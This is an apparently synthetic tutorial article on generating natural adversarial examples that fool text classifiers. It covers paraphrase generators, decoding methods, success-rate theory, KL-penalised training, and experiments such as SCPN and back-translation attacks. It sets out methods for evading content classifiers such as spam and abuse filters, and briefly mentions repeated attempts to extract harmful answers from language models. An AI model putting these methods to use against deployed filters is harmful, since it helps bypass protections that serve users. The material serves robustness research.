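# Natural adversarial examples for text classifiers from sequence-to-sequence models, and why few of them succeed

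## The task: rewriting a text so that a classifier errs and a reader does not

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, websites to find abusive comments, and traders to sort financial news into good and bad. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong but a human reader does not. Most published attacks swap single words or letters. Less often, researchers train a language model to rewrite the whole text, aiming to fool the classifier while preserving naturalness, which means that readers find the text coherent and well formed and think it likely that a person wrote it. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier, and the model that rewrites the text is called the generator.

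### Three conditions

For a text x, a classifier computes a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to one. The classifier's label, f(x), is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One review complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, and the classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. Their program replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "kids" with "youngsters", and "considered" with "regarded". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although any reader would still see that it was negative.

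Confidence is useful to an attacker because it can change before the label does. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes a common aim of an attack as raising 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. If an edit raises 1 − p from 0.1 to 0.4, the attacker knows that it helped, even though with two classes the label changes only above 0.5.

Let y be the true label of the original x, and let x′ be the altered text. Then x′ is an adversarial example if:

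1. f(x) = y, so the classifier gets the original right;
2. f(x′) ≠ y, so it no longer gives that label to the altered text;
3. the true label of x′ is still y.

Condition 1 prevents texts that the classifier already got wrong from counting as successful attacks. Condition 2 accepts any wrong class, whereas a "targeted" attack must produce a particular one. Condition 3 is label preservation, as judged by a human reader. Whether a rewrite preserves the label depends on the task. Turning "the movie is great" into "the movie is awful" preserves the label if the classes are topics (film, sport, politics) but changes it if they are sentiments. Preserving the label is also a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. For example, "the soundtrack is great" makes a different claim from "the movie is great", but both are positive.

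A program that could tell whether condition 3 holds for every text would be a perfect classifier. Nobody has such a program, so experimenters use validity constraints, which are automatic checks such as a minimum similarity of meaning or a grammar score. These checks catch only some of the bad rewrites.

### Why images are easier

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them by an amount too small to see. *Adversarial Gain* (2018), which collects definitions of adversarial examples, quotes one that assumes a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object an image shows. A photograph of a cat with invisible noise added is still a photograph of a cat, so it meets condition 3 automatically.

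Alzantot and colleagues point out that a reader can see every change to a sentence, and that replacing one word can reverse its meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), still names the same two difficulties for attacks on language: text comes in discrete units, and the altered version has to preserve the meaning. Take "the movie is great" again, with sentiment as the task. Changing one word in four gives "the movie is awful", which is grammatical, and the classifier goes from positive to negative. Conditions 1 and 2 hold, but the classifier has made no mistake, because the sentiment has changed too. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *HotFlip* with "good" and "bad", noting that one expects the model to answer differently after such a change.

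A program that searches for harmless substitutes can change a text's meaning by accident. Many attacks look for synonyms in a word embedding, a table that gives each word a position in space according to the words around it in ordinary writing. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) warn that a word's neighbours in such a table include its opposites. "Fast" sits close to "slow" because people use the two in the same kinds of sentence. Some attacks, including TextFooler, use corrected embeddings that push opposites apart. Even so, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) includes a TextFooler result in which a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier's prediction changed from negative (83.9%) to positive (99.8%). An automatic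 count records this as a success, though a reader could well agree that the new sentence is positive.

Stricter rules help with this, but they leave fewer successful attacks. In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word swap only if the two words were close in the embedding space and had the same part of speech, and they barred swaps of common function words. Under these rules, they found one- or two-word attacks for 41 texts, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

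A good paraphrase changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so paraphrasing seems an obvious way to create adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) calls it the direct counterpart of image noise, but adds distracting sentences instead, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and reliable paraphrases were too hard to produce. Researchers returned to paraphrasing because sequence-to-sequence models later made fluent paraphrases easy to generate.

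### How an encoder-decoder writes a sentence

A sequence-to-sequence model takes in one text and puts out another, as in translation or summarising. The usual design is the encoder-decoder. The encoder turns the original into lists of numbers that represent its tokens (words or pieces of words) in their context. The decoder then writes the new text from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the original and whatever it has written so far. A decoding method picks one, the decoder appends it, and the process repeats until the pick is an end marker. For a three-token output the probability of the whole is a product:

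p(w₁w₂w₃ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | w₁, x) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, x)

The decoding method matters a good deal to an attacker, who wants many candidates that differ from one another and that all make sense.

Beam search looks for the most probable output by keeping several partial sentences at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Always taking the most likely next token leads through A to a total probability of 0.30. A beam search of width two keeps both A and B and finds the path through B, which has probability 0.36. With width 48, the search keeps 48 partial sentences at every step and can return 48 finished ones. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that beam search leads a model into repetitive loops when it continues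 a story freely. They add that the problem is milder when the input tightly constrains the output, as in translation. Paraphrase is similarly constrained. The drawback for an attacker is that the 48 sentences may differ by only a comma or a single word. Diverse beam search, as described in *Neural Language Generation* (2020), adds a term to the score that favors differences between the partial sentences.

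Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Nucleus sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. For example, after "The film is", a model might give "great" 50%, "good" 30%, "fine" 15% and "purple" 5%. With a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps "great", "good" and "fine", rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and never picks "purple". In a real vocabulary, it cuts off tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which Holtzman and colleagues blame for the incoherence of unrestricted sampling.

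Temperature changes the probabilities before the model samples a word. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature t, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 0.5, the probability of "great" rises to 68% and that of "purple" drops below 1%. At t = 2, they are 38% and 12%. Higher temperatures make the text less predictable and more varied, but also produce more nonsense.

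### Searching each time, or training once

The older approach, token modification, starts from the original text and changes it piece by piece until the label flips. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for such attacks, builds each of them from four parts: a goal (usually any wrong label), a set of allowed changes, a set of constraints, and a search method. A typical run first ranks the words by how far the victim classifier's confidence falls when each is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it tries substitutes, discards those that break a constraint, keeps the one that lowers that confidence most, and moves on to the next word. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) formally defines the attack as a search through the set of texts around x that the allowed changes and constraints permit, looking for one that the victim misclassifies.

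The survey by Roth and colleagues lists what the changes can be. Some attacks imitate typing errors or use look-alike characters; others take synonyms from a thesaurus, neighbours from an embedding, or a language model's guesses for a blanked-out word. The search can be greedy, or it can breed a population of altered texts over many generations, as the program of Alzantot and colleagues does. (Some of these attacks use beam search too, over sequences of edits and not over sentences in the making.)

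A search has to start again with every new text. In 2018 a successful attack on a film review took Alzantot and colleagues 43.5 seconds on average. A generator is trained beforehand, so it can rewrite a new text without repeating that work. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, put the time for a trained rewriter at a few milliseconds, compared with minutes or even hours for a search. Their generator sent the target classifier 48 texts per original, while the most thorough search they ran needed an average of 976 for film reviews and 1,331 for financial news.

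Those figures exclude training, which took about 4 to 64 hours on one graphics processor and also queries the victim classifier. Four hours is enough time for about 330 searches at the 2018 speed. The comparison is rough because the machines and texts differ, but it suggests that a generator is worth training only for someone with many texts to attack.

The other difference is in the range of edits. Token modification leaves the structure of a sentence largely unchanged, while a generator can move a clause to the front, turn a statement into a question or replace a whole phrase. A token-modification attack can also limit the damage in advance. Alzantot and colleagues, for example, allowed changes to at most 20% of a review's words, so at least four fifths of the original always survived. A generator has no such limit built in, so limiting the damage is left to the validity constraints.

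### What the attacker can see, and how studies count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim classifier, including its internal parameters. HotFlip, for example, computes the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's error grows as each input character changes, and uses that single calculation to estimate which letter to swap. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send texts and read the classifier's answers. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the answers include confidences, and decision-based ones, where the attacker sees only the label. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box, as when the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its parameters. Roth and colleagues' attack needs only the victim's confidence, and they note that it is grey-box or black-box depending on the definition. Under NIST's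 definition, it is black-box and score-based. Assuming access to confidences is fairly realistic, since many classifiers on public model sites report them.

A generator can write any number of versions of a text, so studies give it several tries. The nominal success rate is the share of originals for which at least one of n candidates flips the label and passes the validity constraints. In the 2024 experiments, n was 48. The rate depends heavily on n. If each candidate independently had a 5% chance of success, one try would succeed for 5% of originals and 48 tries for about 91%. Real candidates resemble one another, so the gain is smaller, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without its n. The rate is called nominal because people have not yet judged the texts, and it falls once they do.

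### One question and its rewrites

Identifying what kind of answer a question needs helps a question-answering system find it. For this purpose, Li and Roth sorted several thousand questions into six broad classes in *Learning Question Classifiers*: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value. Roth and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on these data and reported the following results for one question. The last row comes from their trained paraphraser.

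| Version | Text | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What do the Japanese call Japan? | Entity |
| Quick token-modification attack | What do the Japanese mean Japan? | Description |
| Thorough token-modification attack | What do the Japanese in Japan? | Description |
| Trained paraphraser | How do the Japanese call Japan? | Abbreviation |

Condition 1 holds because the University of Pennsylvania's class list puts "equivalent terms" under entity, and "What do Italians call Florence?" has that label in the copy of the data hosted on Hugging Face. Condition 2 holds for all three rewrites because none of the new labels is entity.

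Condition 3 is harder to judge because neither question is grammatical. A charitable reader might repair "What do the Japanese mean Japan?" to "What do the Japanese mean by Japan?", which asks for a description, and then the victim classifier is right. "What do the Japanese in Japan?" is missing its verb, and the most likely repair, "What do the Japanese do in Japan?", also points to a description.

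The paraphraser's version is better. Most readers will take "How do the Japanese call Japan?" as a learner's way of asking for the name, so the meaning survives and the label stays entity. The opening "How" does not rule out that label, since the same data on Hugging Face also counts a question about how to say something in Latin as an equivalent term. A literal-minded reader could object that the question now asks about the manner of calling, which belongs under description. On that reading, the victim classifier would still be wrong to choose abbreviation, but the rewrite would not be an adversarial example, because its true label would have changed. Roth and colleagues describe their rewrites as linguistically correct, but this one is unnatural, because a native speaker would write "What" instead of "How".

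Their other two examples are weaker. "Where does one find Rider College?" became "How does one find Rider College?", and the classifier's prediction changed from location to abbreviation. But the dataset labels "How do you get to the top of the Eiffel Tower?" as description, because it concerns the manner of an action, so by the dataset's own conventions the true label has probably changed. The other original question was about how to get free technical information on electric vehicles, and the paraphraser turned it into "can someone help me get free technical information about electric vehicles?" The paraphrase is fluent and makes the same request, but it is a yes-or-no question that calls for an action, a kind that Li and Roth expressly left out of their scheme. They also warn that the boundaries between classes are unclear, and their annotators had to choose a single label for each question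 even where several would fit.

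## Theory: how often natural text should fool an accurate classifier

Suppose a classifier labels 96% of test texts correctly, and a generator's rewrites are indistinguishable from those texts. About 4% of the rewrites will then fool the classifier, because that is its error rate on such texts. This is the simplest reason to expect natural adversarial examples to be rare. This argument applies to a generator that doesn't use the classifier, and is much weaker when an attacker can try many times or learn from the classifier's outputs. It also assumes that "natural" means "typical of the test data", which is open to dispute.

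### The base rate

For a true label y, let D be the distribution of test texts with that label. The victim classifier's error rate on them is

e = P(f(x) ≠ y), for x drawn from D.

If a generator's rewrites all keep the label y and, pooled over many originals, also follow D, they fool the classifier with the same probability e, because the classifier's output depends only on the text. To fool it more often than this, a generator has to write texts that are unusual for the test data, or pick out the ordinary texts that this particular classifier gets wrong.

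In an actual attack the rate should be somewhat below e. Attackers start from originals that the classifier got right, and a classifier that is right about a text is probably right about most paraphrases of it. Suppose e is 5%, and the classifier errs on half the rewrites of texts that it already got wrong. Those rewrites account for 2.5 of the 5 percentage points. The other 2.5 points have to come from the 95% of originals that it got right, so a rewrite of one of those has a 2.6% chance of fooling it. (The rates are invented to show the arithmetic.)

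Real generators also sometimes change the true label, in which case the classifier should change its label too. Let a be the probability that a rewrite changes the true label, and assume two classes with the same error rate e. A rewrite then flips the classifier's label while keeping the true one with probability (1 − a)e, and flips both labels with probability a(1 − e). If a and e are both 5%, these probabilities are equal, so half of the classifier's flips are not adversarial examples. If a better classifier lowers e to 1% while a stays at 5%, only 16% of the flips are adversarial examples. These rates are invented too, but in general, the more accurate the classifier, the larger the share of apparent successes that are changes in the true label, unless the validity constraints also improve.

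In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used a program that edits a text word by word. It samples the results in proportion to the probability that a language model gives the sentence, multiplied by the probability that the classifier gives it a wrong label. Neither factor depends on the edited text's true label. For film reviews, they barred edits to negations and sentiment words, and volunteers confirmed 97% to 99% of a small sample of the attacks. They had no such rule for a second task, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence described a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second said that "a male has a device near his mouth". The program changed "mouth" to "car", and the classifier switched from "entailment" to "neutral", the correct label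 for the edited pair.

### Errors on the manifold

Image researchers call adversarial examples that are typical of the data "on-manifold". The images that a source can produce form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel grids, and invisible noise nearly always pushes an image off it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image x′ with f(x′) ≠ y for which y is still the most probable label under the true data distribution. This definition also requires the label to be preserved, but the data distribution determines the correct label instead of a human reader.

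Stutz and his co-authors argue that such examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new data of the kind the classifier was built for. To test this, they used a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions. Because they knew the program, they could search over its settings instead of over pixels, which ensured that the images stayed on the manifold. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, while the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed.

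The manifold for pictures of clothing is unknown, so the experiments on them used a generative model trained to approximate it, and the link between test error and attack success became looser. Text is similar, since a paraphraser only approximates what people write.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, found a similar pattern in language. Their generator turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence. The attack finds the numbers that correspond to the original sentence and looks for the smallest change to them that yields a sentence with a different predicted label. On the same follows-or-not task, the average change needed rose with the classifier's accuracy, from 0.12 at 62% accuracy to 0.14 at 70% and 0.26 at 89%. But Zhao and colleagues only assume that small changes preserve the true label, and they acknowledge that large ones may not, so some of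 the larger changes may have produced sentences whose true label was different.

A low error rate means that an attacker who draws texts at random will find few mistakes, but one who searches for them may still succeed. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this with artificial data. A network was trained to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A search that followed the network's gradients without leaving the sphere still found mistakes, on average only 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

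They also proved a bound for this data set that holds for any classifier. If the error rate is e and there are n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the expression comes to 0.10. Doubling that distance would mean cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. (The formula is theirs, the two worked values are not.)

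The bound applies only loosely to real data. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59. For a real network with 0.7% error, the average distance was 1.3, so geometry alone did not force its mistakes to be so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Sentences are discrete, so a theorem about distances in continuous space cannot apply to them directly, but the difference between drawing examples and searching for them still applies.

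Later work on images also weakens the assumption that on-manifold adversarial examples are rare. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks held approximately to the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports that the mistakes found by an on-manifold attack lay further from the boundary between the classes than those found in ordinary testing, so they were less excusable as borderline cases.

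### What repeated tries add

If each rewrite independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 4%, the chance of fooling the classifier at least once is 34% in ten tries, 86% in 48 and 98% in a hundred. An attacker who tries many times should therefore fool it on most original texts, even without learning anything from it.

Results that Roth and colleagues published in 2024 can be used to test the independence assumption, because they ran their paraphraser before training it as well as after. The untrained model produced 48 rewrites of each question. An average of 1.9 of them fooled the question classifier and passed the validity constraints, so p is about 4%. If rewrites succeeded independently, 86% of the questions would have at least one successful rewrite, but only 42% did. Against a second, smaller classifier, the average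 was 2.3, which gives a prediction of 90%, but the actual figure was 47%. These predictions are not in the paper, and they assume that the averages cover all the questions. If 1.9 is the average over only the questions with a successful rewrite, p drops to 1.7% and the prediction to 55%, which is still too high.

One reason for the gap is that some originals are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose half of them have an 8% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 4%, but 48 tries fool the classifier on only 49% of the originals, and doubling the tries raises that to 50%. Any spread in the individual rates lowers this share, because the chance that all n tries fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal rates is higher than its value at the average rate.

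*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents the same effect when language models repeatedly attempt mathematics problems, and in repeated attempts to get harmful answers from the models. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over problems, that chance shrinks much more slowly when a few problems have success rates close to zero.

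The other reason is that many of the 48 rewrites are near-copies of one another, so the tries are not independent. On the figures for question classification, 48 rewrites did the work of about 14 independent ones. The totals cannot show how much of this comes from near-copies and how much from differences between originals, but near-copies seem to matter. On film reviews, the untrained paraphraser's success rate was 14.5% with plain beam search. It rose to 20.6% and then 24.5% as Roth and colleagues forced more variety into the search, with 48 rewrites each time. (Variety also brings in odder wordings, which may fool a classifier more often for that reason alone.)

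### What training under a KL penalty can achieve

An attacker can also train the generator to make successful rewrites more probable. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a text, a program computes a score called the reward, r, and training raises the probability of texts that score well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if training maximizes only the reward, the best policy is to write the single highest-scoring text every time. They add that researchers have seen fluency and variety decline in practice, in tasks from translation to storytelling.

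The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which charges the generator for drifting away from the model it started as. Let ρ(x′|x) be the probability that the original paraphraser gives to the rewrite x′, and π(x′|x) the probability under the generator in training. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two, over rewrites that the generator writes:

KL(π‖ρ) = E[log π(x′|x) − log ρ(x′|x)].

It is zero if the two models are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training then maximises

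J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖ρ),

where β sets the price of drifting. To find the best π, define

π*(x′|x) = ρ(x′|x) exp(r/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log ρ = log π* + log Z − r/β. Substituting this into J cancels the reward terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The sampling rule of Zhang and colleagues has the same form, with the classifier's probability for the wrong label in place of exp(r/β).

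At the optimum, two rewrites with the same reward keep the relative odds they had before training. So if real adversarial examples and texts whose true label has changed get the same reward, they stay in their original proportions. In the earlier example, where a and e were both 5%, 9.5% of the rewrites flipped the predicted label, and half of those flips were invalid. Training could raise the 9.5% to nearly 100%, but half would still be invalid.

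The cost of such a rise is easiest to work out when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let p be the original model's probability of success and q the target. The cheapest way to get there is to multiply the probability of every success by q/p and of every failure by (1 − q)/(1 − p), since any further reshuffling adds to the divergence. The least possible cost is therefore

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

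a formula that Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives along with its ceiling of −log p for perfect success. The following values come from putting numbers into it and are not in the paper.

| Success before training | Least KL for 90% success | Least KL for 100% success | β that gives 90% | Average tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6 nats | 3.2 nats | 0.19 | 25 |
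| 1 in a million | 12.1 nats | 13.8 nats | 0.06 | 1,000,000 |

A typical rewrite is about 13 times as probable under the trained generator as under the original paraphraser at 2.6 nats, and about 180,000 times as probable at 12.1 nats. Going from 4% to 90% is thus a modest change, and in principle the generator can achieve it by producing only rewrites that the paraphraser would have produced anyway.

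The average is again misleading because some originals are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose half the originals start at 8% and the other half at one in a million. The mean is 4%, but bringing every original to 90% takes 7.0 nats on average, compared with 2.6 if they all started at 4%. A generator under a strict penalty will therefore do better by concentrating on the originals that were already vulnerable.

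In practice, the KL penalty may have little effect. Roth and colleagues set β to 0.4, but their rewards run up to 10, and they divide the log probabilities by the length of the text. For a 12-token rewrite, a drift of 12.1 nats would subtract about 0.4 points, while a complete success earns 10, so the penalty would not prevent a very high nominal success rate.

A weak penalty can lead a model to produce almost the same output every time, as Dymetman shows with a toy example. The model generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence succeeds if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the ideal distribution over all nine successful sequences. As Dymetman weakened the penalty, the success rate approached 100%, but almost every sequence was 0, 0, 0. A generator of adversarial text could similarly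 repeat one phrase that fools the classifier in everything it writes.

### Waiting for the first success

Training on a success-or-failure reward can only reinforce successes that actually occur, and the first takes 1/p tries on average. Roth and colleagues trained on 2,972 film-review texts, with one rewrite of each per pass and at most 100 passes, or 297,200 rewrites in all. At p = 4%, the first pass alone would contain about 119 successes. At one in a million, there is a 74% chance that the whole run would contain none. (This is a calculation from their settings, not a result of theirs.)

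Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a more hopeful result for GRPO, a training method that generates a group of outputs and scores each against the group's average. With a KL penalty and a success-or-failure reward, the probability of success settles above its starting value, as long as that value is not zero. But the proof assumes ideal updates that use the exact probability of success. With a finite group, learning depends on whether a success turns up. If the probability of success is 4%, a success is weighted 4.9 and a failure −0.2, so one successful rewrite has a strong effect. If every output in the group fails, they all score the same and the reward provides nothing to learn from. This would happen in nearly every group if the probability were one in a million.

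Attackers who can see the classifier's confidence can start improving their generator long before its first success. Roth and colleagues reward any valid rewrite that lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label, even if the predicted label does not change. The 1/p wait is mainly a problem for attackers who see only the predicted label, or whose validity constraints reject almost everything the generator writes.

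### Natural but unusual text

In the base-rate argument, "natural" means "typical of the test data", but readers use the word more broadly. A film review phrased as a string of questions, or in the style of a legal judgment, can be natural English and still be rare in the classifier's training data. Classifiers tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of text, so one with a low average error rate can still do badly on some of them. Attacks that use paraphrasers designed to change a sentence's syntax exploit this.

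Suppose 95% of test texts are familiar and the classifier gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 5% are unusual and it gets 42% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 4%. A generator that writes only unusual texts will fool the classifier 42% of the time, and its prose may still seem natural to readers. It can do this without any information about which individual texts fool the classifier. If a paraphraser already writes unusual texts 5% of the time, making it write only those changes its output distribution by only 3.0 nats. These rates are again invented, but they show that a low test error does not guarantee that natural adversarial examples are rare.

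Unusual text also has a drawback for the attacker, because its true label is often less clear. The fluent request about electric vehicles, for example, fitted none of Li and Roth's classes.

The argument still supports a narrower prediction. A generator that gets no feedback should fool the classifier, on each try, about as often as human-written texts of the same style and label do. If its rewrites succeeded much more often, the theory would be wrong about them. High success after training or a long search would not contradict the theory. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues' program fooled a classifier on at least 98.7% of film reviews, but the classifier was only 83.1% accurate, and the program queried it hundreds of times per review. At an error rate of 17%, at least one of just 48 independent tries would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

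The validated success rate depends on how often rewrites change the true label and how many of those changes the validity constraints catch. Only experiments can measure these, so the theory doesn't set a ceiling on that rate either. The narrower prediction can also be tested, by comparing the classifier's error rate on the rewrites with its error rate on texts that people wrote in the generator's style.

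## Experiments with paraphrase models that get no feedback from the classifier

The simplest attack with a paraphraser, called generate-and-test, is to write several paraphrases of a text, run the victim classifier on each, and keep any that change the classifier's label. The classifier's outputs determine which paraphrases count as successes but are never fed back to the paraphraser, so it writes the same sentences whatever the victim is, as did the untrained paraphraser in Roth and colleagues' experiments. Iyyer (2020), in the lecture *Paraphrase generation*, counts an example as "broken" if the classifier labels the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. The lecture adds that this count is valid only if the paraphrase still has the original's label, so someone has to check that it does.

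### Paraphrasing to a chosen sentence structure

Back-translation means translating a sentence into another language and then back, which usually keeps the meaning but changes the wording slightly. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) used more than 50 million sentence pairs made this way. The pairs came from texts that exist in both English and Czech. A translation system turned the Czech side into English, which gave a second English version of each sentence. In one example, a long question about whether something is really a topic to discuss with your priest is paired with "isn't that more a topic for your priest?"

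Plain back-translation tends to keep a sentence's structure and replace a few words. To get paraphrases with new structures, Iyyer and colleagues built a syntactically controlled paraphrase network, or SCPN, which takes the desired structure as an extra input. It works like this:

1. A parser turns each sentence in the collection into a parse, a tree that groups words into phrases and phrases into clauses.
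2. The top two levels of a parse serve as a template. The template for "She drove home." is a sentence made of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.
3. The parse generator, an encoder-decoder, takes the original sentence's parse and a template, and writes a full parse that fits the template.
4. The paraphraser, another encoder-decoder, takes the original sentence and the full parse, and writes the new sentence. Before each word, the decoder computes a weighted average over the encoded sentence and another over the encoded parse, so the relevant part of each counts most.
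5. Two filters discard paraphrases that share too few word sequences with the original (an overlap below 0.5) or whose sentence embedding is too far from the original's (a similarity below 0.7).

The back-translated pairs are the training data for step 4. The paraphraser receives the first sentence of a pair and the parse of the second, and learns to write the second. Step 3 exists because a paraphraser given only a template tended to write short, formulaic sentences and lose the meaning.

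Crowdworkers rated 100 of SCPN's filtered outputs and judged 62% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not paraphrases. Plain back-translation did about equally well (65%, 17% and 18%). Some of SCPN's failures came from forcing a sentence into an unsuitable template. For example, "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "look at the time the thief comes."

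### Controlled paraphrase against plain back-translation

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two classifiers, both recurrent networks of a kind standard before 2018. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 83.1% accuracy. The other judged entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), with 82.1% accuracy. For entailment, they paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair. SCPN generated one paraphrase for each of ten templates, drawn at random from the 20 most common. They compared these paraphrases with the ten most probable back-translations from a beam search. For each method and task, crowdworkers labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases, and a paraphrase counted as valid if their label matched the original's.

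| Task | Generator | Broken | Judged valid | Broken × valid | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% | 31.4% |
| Film sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% | 20.0% |
| Entailment | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% | 19.8% |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% | 11.2% |

The "broken × valid" column, which is not in the paper, is a rough validated success rate. SCPN is still well ahead on both tasks by that measure. The differences in validity are less certain, because with 100 examples each, a nine-point gap could be due to chance. The validity figures may also be a little too low, since crowdworkers would probably disagree with the official labels of some unaltered sentences.

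None of these rates is surprisingly high. The sentiment classifier got 17% of ordinary test sentences wrong, and at that rate at least one of ten independent tries would fool it 84% of the time. Back-translation falls particularly far short of this, probably because its ten candidates are so alike. More than a quarter of its outputs had the same template as the input. Iyyer and colleagues also tried diverse beam search to make the back-translations more varied, but crowdworkers then rated 49% of the results as not paraphrases.

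SCPN's successes were mostly changes of word order. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. In an entailment example, SCPN changed the first sentence from "The man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall" to "The man, at the base of the waterfall, is standing in the water", and the classifier no longer labeled it as implying that a man was standing in the water at the base of a waterfall. Both new predictions were wrong. Back-translation's successes were mostly word substitutions, such as "weakness" for "frailty".

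For the last column of the table, Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the training data, gave each paraphrase its original's label, and retrained the classifiers on the larger set. The share of film sentences that SCPN broke fell from 41.8% to 31.4%, while test accuracy went from 83.1% to 83.0%. The improvement on entailment was larger. Iyyer and colleagues caution that this shows robustness only to the templates used in both training and attack. Nearly a third of the film sentences still broke, even though reusing the templates favoured the classifier. Part of the gain may also be spurious, because the true label of some added paraphrases differed from the original's, and a classifier can learn to repeat the old label on those.

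### Replacement rules mined from paraphrases

SCPN gives each sentence its own set of rewrites. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for single edits that cause errors across many sentences. They also started from back-translation, this time through French and Portuguese, and they scored each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by

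S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

where P(x′|x) is the probability that translating x out and back gives x′. The division is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly over them, which would make each one look bad. P(x|x), the probability of getting the sentence itself back, corrects for this. Judgments by crowdworkers set the lowest acceptable score, 0.0008.

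The tests of individual paraphrases had an unusually strict human check. For each of 100 film sentences that the target classifier had labelled correctly, at least ten people rated how close in meaning the sentence was to the highest-scoring paraphrase that changed the classifier's prediction. The paraphrase passed for 26% of the sentences. When people could choose the closest of the top five paraphrases, the rate rose to 33%. On a second task, multiple-choice questions about pictures, the rates were 36% and 45%. The target models were weak, with error rates of 22% on film sentences and 44% on picture questions, and the sentiment classifier was trained on text from one film site and tested on sentences from another.

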